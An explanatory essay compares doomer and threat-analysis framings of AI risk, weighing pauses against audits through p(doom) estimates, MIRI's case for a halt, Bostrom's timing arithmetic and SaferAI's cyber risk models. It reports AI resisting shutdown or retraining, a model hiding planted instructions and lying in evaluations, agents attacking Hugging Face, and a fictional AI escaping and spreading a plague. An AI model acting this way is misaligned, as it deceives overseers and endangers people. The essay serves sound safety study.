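# Doomer and threat-analysis framings of AI risk, and the choice between pausing development and auditing it

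## What are the doomer and threat-analysis framings?

People who think artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe describe the danger in two main ways. Some start from the overall chance of disaster and tend to ask companies and governments to stop or slow development. Others break the danger into specific threats and tend to ask for testing, auditing and safeguards. Both descriptions can fit the same danger. A recent example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which can then do that research faster.

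On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and explained why on the social network X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a huge body of data. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any human. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping models to their intended goals, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Coxon also gave up his equity to leave and said that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners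 (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*, Axios).

Chris Painter (2025) had described the same danger in quite different terms nineteen months earlier, in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. Painter is policy director of METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In his account, the moment to watch for is when a model can automate AI research. The developer can then no longer put a ceiling on how fast its models improve, so it cannot rule out that they will soon help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. A developer near that point may need security that can keep out foreign states, or a strong argument that its model is under control. If the safeguards are not ready, it halts work on new capabilities until they are.

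Coxon's post is a judgement on AI development as a whole and on the people running it. In the talk, Painter leaves that judgement open and gives developers something to measure and a consequence that depends on the result.

### The basic terms

A framing is a way of describing a problem that makes some causes and remedies look more natural than others. The doomer framing describes advanced AI mainly by the chance that it destroys or permanently disempowers humanity. The threat-analysis framing describes specific threats, each with a cause, a path to harm, a likelihood and possible safeguards. Both deal with catastrophic risk, which is the risk of harm so large that a society or the whole species might never recover.

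Threat analysis typically produces a threat model, a written account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what would stop it. The doomer framing more often comes with a p(doom), the probability a person states that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

Two people who quote a p(doom) may be answering different questions. Shapira asked Harlan Stewart for his in *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, an episode of the podcast Doom Debates. Stewart works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, but was speaking for himself. He put the overall chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at 60% to 90%, and the chance of disaster at probably over 90% if someone built a superintelligence tomorrow with current methods. He said most of his optimism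 comes from the possibility that people won't build it.

The gap between those two figures shows that a high p(doom) is partly a forecast of what people will choose to do. If the risk is 90% when somebody builds the system and zero when nobody does, an overall figure of 60% implies a two-in-three chance that somebody builds it (0.60 ÷ 0.90). A pause that worked would therefore lower p(doom). Shapira then asked for a single number under another definition, the chance that in a couple of decades the future will hold less value than the past did. Stewart said 75%, and Shapira's own figure is about 50%.

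A pause is a halt to training or developing models above some limit, by one company, several, or all. An audit is an independent check of a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. The two remedies can overlap because an auditor may conclude that a company should halt, and a pause among rivals requires someone to check that they comply.

### The word "doomer"

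The label "doomer" came into the AI debate from internet slang, where it is one of several mocking words that rhyme with "boomer". People use it loosely. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how its author had taken the word to mean someone with a p(doom) above about 80%, then asked a few people at a party and heard several other definitions.

The essay objects to the label "doomer" mainly because it turns a belief into an identity. People can revise a conclusion when the evidence changes, but they tend to defend their membership in a group. It adds that outsiders use the word far more often than the people it is applied to, and suggests "AI pessimist" as a short alternative. A longer phrase that states the actual view would be better still, because it makes talking about people slightly harder than talking about arguments.

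Journalists mostly use "doomer" as shorthand. Matteo Wong's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, published in The Atlantic in August 2025, describes what he saw as a drift towards fatalism. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, told him that time had run out to put sufficient technological safeguards in place. Wong also quoted Max Tegmark, the MIT professor whose Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Garrison Lovely applied the word more broadly in MIT Technology Review. His page on that article, *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, lists interviews with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI. Readers can learn little about Soares's or Bengio's views from a label applied to both.

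*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump called AI doomerism a "hoax", putting it in the same class as the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He told a technology conference over a speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over" while Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was on stage. Trump's adviser David Sacks has spoken of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI doomerism* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang said there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. Huang also called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, irresponsible for spreading "doomsday narratives".

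People called doomers disagree about how hard to resist the label. Stewart dislikes it and tries not to spread it, but he sympathises with journalists who need a quick name for an unfamiliar group, and he thinks resisting it is nearly hopeless. Shapira is content to use it. He says about three in four people with no technical background nod along when he suggests that AI might go rogue and kill everybody, so he doubts that the label makes the view sound mad to them. That is his impression from conversations, and others at MIRI see it differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, says he hates the term.

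### Amodei's warning and the replies

Amodei had himself warned against doomerism in January 2026, eight months before Huang's attack, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI. He used the word for the belief that doom is inevitable, which he called both false and self-fulfilling, and more broadly for thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way. During 2023 and 2024, he wrote, some of the least sensible voices rose to the top, using the language of religion and science fiction and calling for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He thought this was bound to cause a backlash that would polarise the issue and leave nobody able to act on it. In a footnote he made the same complaint about people who promise salvation through AI.

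Many pessimists hold that training an AI on a wide range of goals will teach it to seek power, because power helps with nearly all of them. Amodei replied that they mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof, and that models have turned out to be stranger and less single-minded than the theory assumes. He accepted a weaker version of the argument, that misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) is a real risk because models develop odd behaviours for many reasons and some of those behaviours could be persistent and destructive.

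Stewart and Shapira criticized Amodei's essay on the podcast. Stewart said that his side does not think doom is inevitable, and that if he did, he would relax and do nothing. He cares whether the risk is high enough to justify changing course, including by pausing. He complained that Amodei did not name the people he was criticizing, so none of them could respond, and that calling people quasi-religious adds to the backlash Amodei warns about. Shapira objected most to the tone. Amodei thinks AI that outperforms Nobel laureates may be one or two years away and grants that it might be able to take over the world, but Shapira thinks he does not write as if he believes this.

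The complaint about inevitability is a fair criticism of Amodei's definition but only partly fair to his essay. He also denies that misalignment is even probable "from first principles", whereas Stewart puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% or more. So besides the caricature, there is a real disagreement about whether an argument about incentives can justify drastic action before anyone has a dangerous model to examine. Amodei thinks much stronger measures may well become necessary, but he first wants more evidence of imminent, concrete danger, and enough detail to write rules that would address that danger.

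### Where threat analysis comes from

Engineers were asking for that kind of detail long before modern AI. In the early 1960s, Bell Laboratories developed the fault tree for the Minuteman missile programme. The analyst starts with an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Computer security specialists developed their own version, with an intelligent attacker in place of a failing part. Adam Shostack, who wrote the textbook *Threat Modeling*, is one of its best-known teachers.

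In *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, his colleague Adrienne Dandy summarises his approach as four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job? She thinks they apply as well to an AI model as to a web application, although a model's boundaries are fuzzier and its behaviour less predictable. Dandy complains of "attention-grabbing doom" in headlines about rogue models, and argues that the difficulty is a reason to do threat modelling, not a reason to panic. She is nearly as critical of long catalogues of AI threats, writing that engineers who spend an afternoon on one keep finding things they already knew or could not act on.

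Amodei takes a similar approach on a much larger scale. He asks what a national security adviser should fear if a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appeared, with a population of 50 million. He lists five dangers: the AI might pursue hostile goals of its own; terrorists might use it to cause destruction; a dictator or a company might use it to seize power; it might wreck the labour market; and the speed of change might destabilise societies in ways nobody foresees.

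METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) asks companies to be more exact. Its staff helped devise if-then commitments, under which a company must have specified safeguards in place or stop work if a model reaches a specified capability. Painter says that much of the argument over AI policy stems from disagreement about how soon transformative AI will arrive, and that without a specific threat model people just trade intuitions about the speed of progress. If-then commitments let them avoid that dispute. A sceptic who thinks dangerous abilities are decades away has no reason to object, since they expect that the condition will not be met and the company will not have to act.

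That works as long as both sides trust the tests, and Painter himself expected it to become harder to show by testing that a model lacks a given ability. Automated AI research makes the method even harder to apply. Most threat models cover a single harm, but under this one, nobody can confidently rule out the other harms once a model can improve itself. Painter and Coxon hold similar views on this threat.

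### Framing and remedy

The doomer framing often goes with a call to stop AI development, and threat analysis with a call for tests and audits, but neither framing logically requires its usual response. Yudkowsky fits the usual pattern. *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times profile, opens with him telling the reporter that AI had a 99.5% chance of killing him. Ajeya Cotra does not fit the pattern. She was one of the outside investigators, from METR and the research group Redwood Research, who examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But her article *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

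| | Remedy: halt development | Remedy: test, audit and add safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Doomer framing** | Eliezer Yudkowsky: near-certain catastrophe, so shut it all down | Ajeya Cotra: perhaps the last warning, and a part in the outside investigation |
| **Threat-analysis framing** | Chris Painter: halt if a dangerous ability arrives before its safeguards | Dario Amodei, January 2026: five kinds of risk, limited rules, no general stop |

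Two of these placements are approximate. Cotra's post describes the mechanics of the attack, so it could go in either row, and an incident investigation is similar to an audit but not the same. Painter's halt is conditional, since a company whose models never cross the line would never have to stop. But a company that is unprepared when its models cross the line would have to pause in the full sense, and a threat model would trigger that pause.

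People who describe the danger in the same way can still choose different remedies, because the choice also depends on beliefs that the description doesn't include. Amodei thinks a competent official might call powerful AI the most serious national security threat in a century. He still called stopping it "fundamentally untenable", arguing that other companies would build it nearly as fast and authoritarian states would continue regardless. Someone with a p(doom) of 90% could accept that claim about enforcement. Amodei's position has since changed, and by September 2026 he was among the industry leaders urging restraint.

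A third group rejects the catastrophic focus of both framings. Ruby Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, reads the warnings as ancient anxieties in a new form, more interesting as culture than useful for policy. Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, criticizes the few companies pursuing superintelligence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticize Yudkowsky and Soares in particular for warnings that can't be falsified.

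Huang argued in September 2026 that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm", not hypothetical harm. Taken strictly, that would rule out regulation based on most threat models as well as on prophecies, since a threat model describes a harm before it happens. Later that month, according to Hong, Nvidia released software that confines AI agents to isolated environments and cuts them off if they try to leave.

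## Why do some people conclude that AI development must stop?

The best-known argument for stopping is in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They are not worried about any system that exists today, only about a future superintelligence. If anyone builds one with anything like current techniques, they write, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes the book at length and disputes it, and MIRI's *The Problem* is a shorter statement of the same case. In outline, the argument runs:

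1. Current training methods do not give developers reliable control over an AI's goals.
2. If an AI far more capable than people had the wrong goals, nobody could correct it afterwards.
3. No method for getting the goals right will be ready before companies can build such an AI.
4. So nobody should build one until there is such a method.

Evidence can support or weaken the first three steps, although the third is a forecast. The last step also depends on what people would lose by waiting.

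### Control over an AI's goals

To build a large language model, engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive mathematical structure. An algorithm then adjusts those numbers for months while it processes trillions of words. Yudkowsky and Soares call the result "grown, not crafted". A programmer can read ordinary software line by line, but nobody can predict a model's behaviour by looking at 500 billion numbers.

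In this argument, a system has a goal if it persistently works toward an outcome, whether or not it has emotions. The chess program Stockfish, for example, sets traps, changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it, and never eases off. MIRI argues that any system able to finish long, difficult tasks in an unpredictable world needs the same persistence, and companies are training for it because it is useful. Almost any goal becomes harder to reach once someone switches the system off or retrains it, so a capable AI would have a reason to prevent both, even without an instinct for survival.

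The argument that an AI's goals will be wrong relies on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who survived and reproduced, and it gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to similarly give an AI goals that approximate what its developers rewarded but stop matching their intentions in new conditions.

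Kraus doubts the comparison because evolution had no engineer to supervise it, pause it to check its progress and add clever test cases. MIRI also cites an experiment from January 2024, in which Anthropic researchers trained a model with secret instructions. The model kept them secret during evaluations and reasoned, rather badly, about when to lie. The experiment is evidence that a model can hide a goal, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary training produces a bad one, because the researchers planted the instructions themselves.

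The good behaviour of current models is evidence against this conclusion. The blogger SE Gyges points out in *Against Doom & Pause AI* that ten years ago nobody could convey to a computer what people mean and prefer, and that by 2026 it was possible. MIRI answers that an AI can pass an ethics test without caring about the answers. A model that has read most of what people have written will know what they value whether or not it shares those values. Good behaviour therefore supports current methods only to the extent that it reveals a model's goals, which researchers can't yet inspect directly.

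### The first critical try

When a model misbehaves, engineers usually find out why and train it again. Yudkowsky and Soares think this stops working once an AI is capable enough to take over if it tried, because every earlier test involves a system with no real chance of seizing power, and the first failure after that point could leave no one able to correct it. MIRI compares those earlier tests to judging whether someone would abuse power from how they play a board game when they know you are watching.

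Space probes have a similar problem. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* describes a Mars probe that flew for 330 days before controllers lost contact, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that a valve had leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours into the feed lines, where they exploded when the engine restarted. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky said that none of the difficulties with AI would be impossible for human science to solve if it had a century and unlimited retries.

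Paul Christiano, a researcher on alignment (the work of giving AI the goals its makers intend), thinks Yudkowsky conflates the claim that the critical try has to succeed with the claim that nobody can learn anything from failures before it. A comment on *Irretrievability* quotes Christiano's view that experiments will provide "a lot of feedback about what works". *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* offers a way to use that feedback. Each AI would help to align a successor only slightly smarter than itself, so no system would have to align one vastly smarter. As the work became harder to check, more capable AI would check it.

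For this to work, the first AI in the chain has to be trustworthy and the steps have to stay small. MIRI expects at least one big step. It points to AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to beating any human player in three days. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and most of what an AI would need to take over the world does not. Kraus says Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect such a clean break between AI that is safe to study and AI that could kill everyone. A commenter on *The Problem* likewise thinks the case relies on very fast progress.

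The second premise also assumes that the AI would win. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in a review for the journal *Philosophy Compass*, treat this as a separate step because an AI might seek power and not obtain it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. MIRI says people should picture, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans, although it grants that waiting for experiments would slow them down.

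Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power. Companies and biology laboratories could tighten their security, cheap AI models could monitor the powerful ones, and billions of other AI agents might side with people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to steer those agents either. If they are right, this part of the second premise depends on the first.

Their book includes a story about an AI called Sable, which can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, by the time it finishes training. Sable escapes and starts a plague in a world with no meaningful AI regulation, and its makers do no real safety testing. Kraus found this complacency implausible. In November 2026, AI did help solve the Riemann hypothesis, but by then Anthropic had outside evaluators working inside the company. On this point, at least, events have matched Kraus's view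 better than the story.

### Why time is said to be short

MIRI is reluctant to rule out AI more capable than any human arriving within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it took another two decades. It also thinks alignment could take several generations of researchers. If both estimates are right, the third premise follows.

Much of the urgency comes from the prospect of recursive self-improvement. MIRI says that AI already speeds up software development, including AI research, and that many analysts underestimate how quickly this feedback loop could get out of control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects MIRI's remedy but shares this worry, and proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

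The steps people still have to do limit how fast the loop can run. If agents did half of all the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go twice as fast. For the runaway MIRI fears, AI would have to take over most of the remaining half as well.

Faster research could also help safety, and Kraus calls this perhaps the most important reason for optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to help researchers see problems inside a model, but seeing a problem doesn't fix it. They think an AI able to solve alignment on its own would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell a correct solution from a wrong one. Kraus finds that last claim rather bold. He thinks near-future systems might be capable enough to produce useful ideas and still safe enough to use.

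The record so far is mixed. In July 2023 OpenAI said that its alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence and set up a team to find better ones. It disbanded the team ten months later, after a wave of resignations. *IABIED*, a critique named after the book's initials, disputes Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that scientists have made only a little progress in seventy years. *How hard a problem is alignment?* also credits the field with a good deal of recent progress, but answers "Very likely not" to the question of whether the work will be done in time. The third premise can therefore hold even if the field is advancing well.

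MIRI concludes that the whole world has to halt progress towards superintelligence, because if one cautious company stops alone, the others can carry on. It wants governments to start by building an "off switch", which would involve tracking the relevant hardware and confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. The three premises don't establish whether such a ban could hold.

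### The dispute over p(doom)

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. Some people who want a pause are much less sure. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He doesn't claim this number is precise, but uses it to convey that some of the most fundamental debates about AI are unresolved. He doesn't expect anyone to settle them before it is too late to change course. He wants to pause now because he thinks what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome.

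Critics object that numbers like these have no tested basis. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain can check thousands of past forecasts, but nobody can do that for human extinction. The estimates also vary widely, even from one person. Hinton has called 10% over twenty years a reasonable figure, and at another time put the risk above 50%. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's disbanded team, said in 2023 that the risk was probably between 10% and 90%.

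The probability that all three factual premises hold depends heavily on confidence in each one. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, arrives at 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), close to Irving's figure. To reach 90%, they would have to be about 97% sure of each. The premises are not independent, though, and MIRI would add that many different paths lead to the same disaster. It compares these paths to lottery tickets, nearly all of which lose. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's estimate of more than 98%. It raises the concern that MIRI's overconfidence has made the whole issue less credible.

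Campaigners for a pause reply that a much lower number would be enough to justify one. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* cites AI researchers' average estimate of a 14% chance of "very bad outcomes", such as extinction, from superintelligence. It compares this to boarding a test flight that its engineers think has a 14% chance of crashing. Almost nobody would board, but a passenger who refuses can stay safely at home. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped draw wide attention to these dangers, thinks humanity has no such safe option.

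### What a year of delay costs

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might prevent most of those deaths. Waiting might make superintelligence safer to develop, but people would die in the meantime.

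Suppose, for illustration, that delaying AI by a year would lead to 20 million deaths that AI-driven medicine would have prevented. Counting only the 8.2 billion people now alive, the delay would save as many lives as it loses, in expectation, if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.24 percentage points (20 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0024).

| Fall in extinction risk from a one-year delay | Expected lives saved | Lives lost by waiting | Net effect |
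|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 million | 20 million lost |
| 0.1 percentage points | 8.2 million | 20 million | 11.8 million lost |
| 0.24 percentage points | About 20 million | 20 million | About even |
| 1 percentage point | 82 million | 20 million | 62 million saved |

If the risk from AI does not fall with time, delay loses 20 million lives a year and gains nothing, however high the risk is. The only sensible choices are then to build AI now or never build it. A pause therefore makes sense only if it brings progress on safety, or at least a good chance of it.

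The break-even point depends on the assumptions. Bostrom's daily figure comes to about 62 million deaths a year, and if AI could prevent all of them, a year's delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points to break even. A high risk of extinction lowers the break-even point, since people get the new medicine only if they survive the AI. At Irving's 50%, the expected benefit of launching now is half as large, so the original 0.24 points falls to about 0.12.

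Bostrom counts years of life instead of lives. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone at once, launching now gives people more expected years of life than never launching if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

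On this arithmetic, the gap between MIRI's number and Yudkowsky's is large enough to change the decision. At a 90% risk, launching still gives people an expected 140 years of life. At the 99.5% that Yudkowsky quoted to a reporter, it gives them seven, and never building is the better choice. People who accept Bostrom's method can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about a probability that nobody can check.

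When Bostrom lets the risk fall over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most. The longest delays come at intermediate rates of safety progress, because fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. If the initial risk is extremely high and safety hardly improves, the best choice in his model is never to launch. For many settings he favours moving quickly until the technology exists, then pausing briefly before full deployment. The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short wait, because everyone in it has the same constant risk of dying. With an average of 40 years left to live, one person in 40 dies each year, or about 205 million people, more than three times the real number.

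Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also considers only people who already exist. In a note on the paper, he says that he set aside the question of how to minimise extinction risk for its own sake, and that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. Counting future generations could change the answer completely. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can then be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

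### AI as an ordinary science

Gyges rejects an earlier step in the argument. He sees AI as roughly a normal science, dangerous in the way that physics and biology are, though perhaps more so. He thinks society should manage it in much the same way, even if AI has no real equivalent of uranium or smallpox samples to lock away. He also thinks that campaigning for a ban makes it harder to win support for safety evaluations, release criteria and research into how models work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, hold a similar view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat AI as a tool that people can keep under control and expect its effects to unfold over decades.

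MIRI replies that, unlike a bomb or other dangerous technology, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would work against the country that built it. This reply depends on the first premise, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks current methods already give AI roughly the right goals.

Gyges also argues that people should be less afraid than they were before 2022, when many worried that an AI in somebody's basement could improve itself explosively. Modern AI needs so much electricity and computing power that only about five companies do frontier research. He admits that much more efficient algorithms or computers would weaken this argument. The argument also offers little reassurance about those companies, which already have the data centres and are using AI to speed up their research.

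His last complaint resembles the one Barnett and colleagues make, that believers in inevitable doom never say what would prove them wrong. He writes that computers have learned to understand human values, yet the believers haven't changed their minds. This is a real weakness, because good behaviour today is little evidence against a theory in which a dangerous AI would behave well until it could win. Parts of the argument are easier to test, however. A reliable way to read a model's goals would undermine the first premise, and steady progress in small steps would weaken the second.

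### Whether careful building is enough

Amodei says it is wrong to picture AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. He opposes a pause, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

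MIRI agrees that the risk depends on human choices, which is why it wants people to choose not to build. The two sides differ on whether careful work with current methods can make the risk small. Amodei does not point to a method that guarantees this, and a researcher at his company acknowledges the difficulty on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. The researcher describes a trial-and-error approach called Bumpers, which relies on about six independent safeguards to catch a model that goes wrong, and writes that it "largely gives up on the ability to make highly-confident, principled arguments for safety". The researcher still thinks it is the best option available if capabilities keep improving as fast as the company expects.

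### Too little regulation or too much

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks people worry far too much about stopping AI by mistake. She considers the risk of never starting again low, and compares people who fear it to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She says badly designed rules would mostly slow AI down by accident, and calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" next to those of underregulation.

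wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that the flames may indeed be hard to relight. In this pseudonymous author's account, AI is advancing on a wave of investment, and once the momentum goes, a pause will probably turn into an AI winter, a long period with little money or progress. The author considers never developing superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

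The figures in the illustrative example roughly indicate how long a pause would have to last before Grace was wrong. Removing a 10% risk of extinction would save 820 million lives in expectation, as many as would be lost in 41 years of delay. Removing a 1% risk would save as many as would be lost in about four years.

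## How does threat analysis turn a feared outcome into something testable?

The claim that AI could cause a catastrophe is too broad to test. Threat analysts break it down into narrower claims that somebody can check, usually in this order:

1. Name the harm.
2. Name the person, group or model behaviour that would cause it.
3. List the steps that lead to it.
4. Find the step where AI makes the most difference.
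5. Set a capability threshold, the level of AI ability at which developers should add stronger safeguards or halt.
6. Choose the safeguards.
7. Estimate the risk that remains.
8. State the result as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### From a harm to a threshold

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of GovAI, an AI governance nonprofit, apply most of these steps to a single threat. They focus on economic damage from worms that scramble or wipe data. A worm is a malicious program that spreads between computers on its own. Halstead and Righetti estimate that, of two worms released in 2017, WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion.

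From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms. Security then improved, and the recent major attacks came from states. Halstead and Righetti conclude that many people would be willing to release a damaging worm but few are able to.

Most of them lack an "elite exploit", code that can take over widely used software without the user doing anything. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in both worms. How quickly they did the rest of the work is good evidence that the exploit was the hard part.

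The capability threshold therefore belongs at that step. Halstead and Righetti put it at the point where AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. A company could run a study to test whether its model meets that threshold. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons is looser, requiring that the model give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an introduction to the work of the research group SaferAI, objects that people can read such wording in different ways and that companies can easily revise it when it is inconvenient.

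To compare safeguards, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. The survey described a model that had crossed the threshold and whose developer had published its weights, the numbers that make it work, with no protections. The typical respondent thought the risk would be lower if the developer kept the weights private and trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, or if it gave trusted defenders a four-month head start, but respondents disagreed widely about how much lower. Several doubted that four months was long enough and expected refusals to stop amateurs more than skilled attackers, who might steal the model.

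### Estimating the risk

Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) quantify this kind of threat in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* by multiplying four inputs: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They call the result a risk model.

Suppose 20 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year to extort money from companies. If 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $2 million, the 200 attempts lead to 10 successes and $20 million in losses. If AI then lets each group make 15 attempts a year and raises the success rate to 8%, the 300 attempts lead to 24 successes and $48 million in losses. A safeguard that halves the $28 million increase would reduce annual losses to $34 million.

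| | Groups | Attempts per group | Success rate | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 | 10 | 5% | $20 million |
| AI raises attempts only | 20 | 15 | 5% | $30 million |
| AI raises success only | 20 | 10 | 8% | $32 million |
| AI raises both | 20 | 15 | 8% | $48 million |
| AI raises both and attracts 40 new groups | 60 | 15 | 8% | $144 million |

The higher success rate alone adds $12 million in damage, slightly more than the $10 million from the extra attempts alone. The other $6 million arises because the extra attempts also succeed more often.

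But the number of groups could matter more than either. A 10% error in any input changes the total by 10%, so most of the uncertainty in the total comes from the least certain input. If experts put the success rate between 6% and 10%, the loss is between $36 million and $60 million. If they can't agree whether AI will attract newcomers, the loss could be $48 million or $144 million. Unlike the success rate, which can't exceed 100%, the number of criminals has no such firm limit.

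The success rate depends on a chain of steps. Suppose an attack has four steps, and the groups manage three of them 90% of the time and the other only 7% of the time. Overall, they succeed about 5% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.07). If AI made one of the easy steps certain, the overall rate would rise to only 5.7%, but if it raised success at the hard step from 7% to 11%, the overall rate would rise to 8%. Analysts therefore look for the bottleneck before they decide what to test.

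### Nine cyberattack scenarios

The SaferAI team applied this method to real types of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They started from combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, which can number in the hundreds. They dropped unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military systems, and favoured attacks that were common in the past or that AI seemed likely to help with. Four cybersecurity experts helped them settle on nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

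For each scenario, the team first estimated the risk without AI, using incident reports and past cases. To connect AI test scores to crime, it then ranked the tasks in two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, by difficulty. Experts estimated how likely a particular gang would be to complete a particular step of the attack if it had an AI that could do every task up to a given level. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They answered again after a group discussion. A computer then drew random combinations of values from their ranges to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

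This takes a lot of work. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies, each made about 50 estimates, and the exercise took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked its answers.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss, and AI that could do every task in the tests raised it further. In the other two, espionage by top states and ransomware against large companies, late-2025 AI lowered the expected loss. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder such skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the team had used for the risk without AI, which by itself lowered the average.

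Human and simulated experts both assessed the ransomware scenario for smaller companies, so it offers a check on the rest. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate. Eight of the nine results rely on simulated experts, so they may well be too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and SaferAI had not yet compared its models with real losses when it published them.

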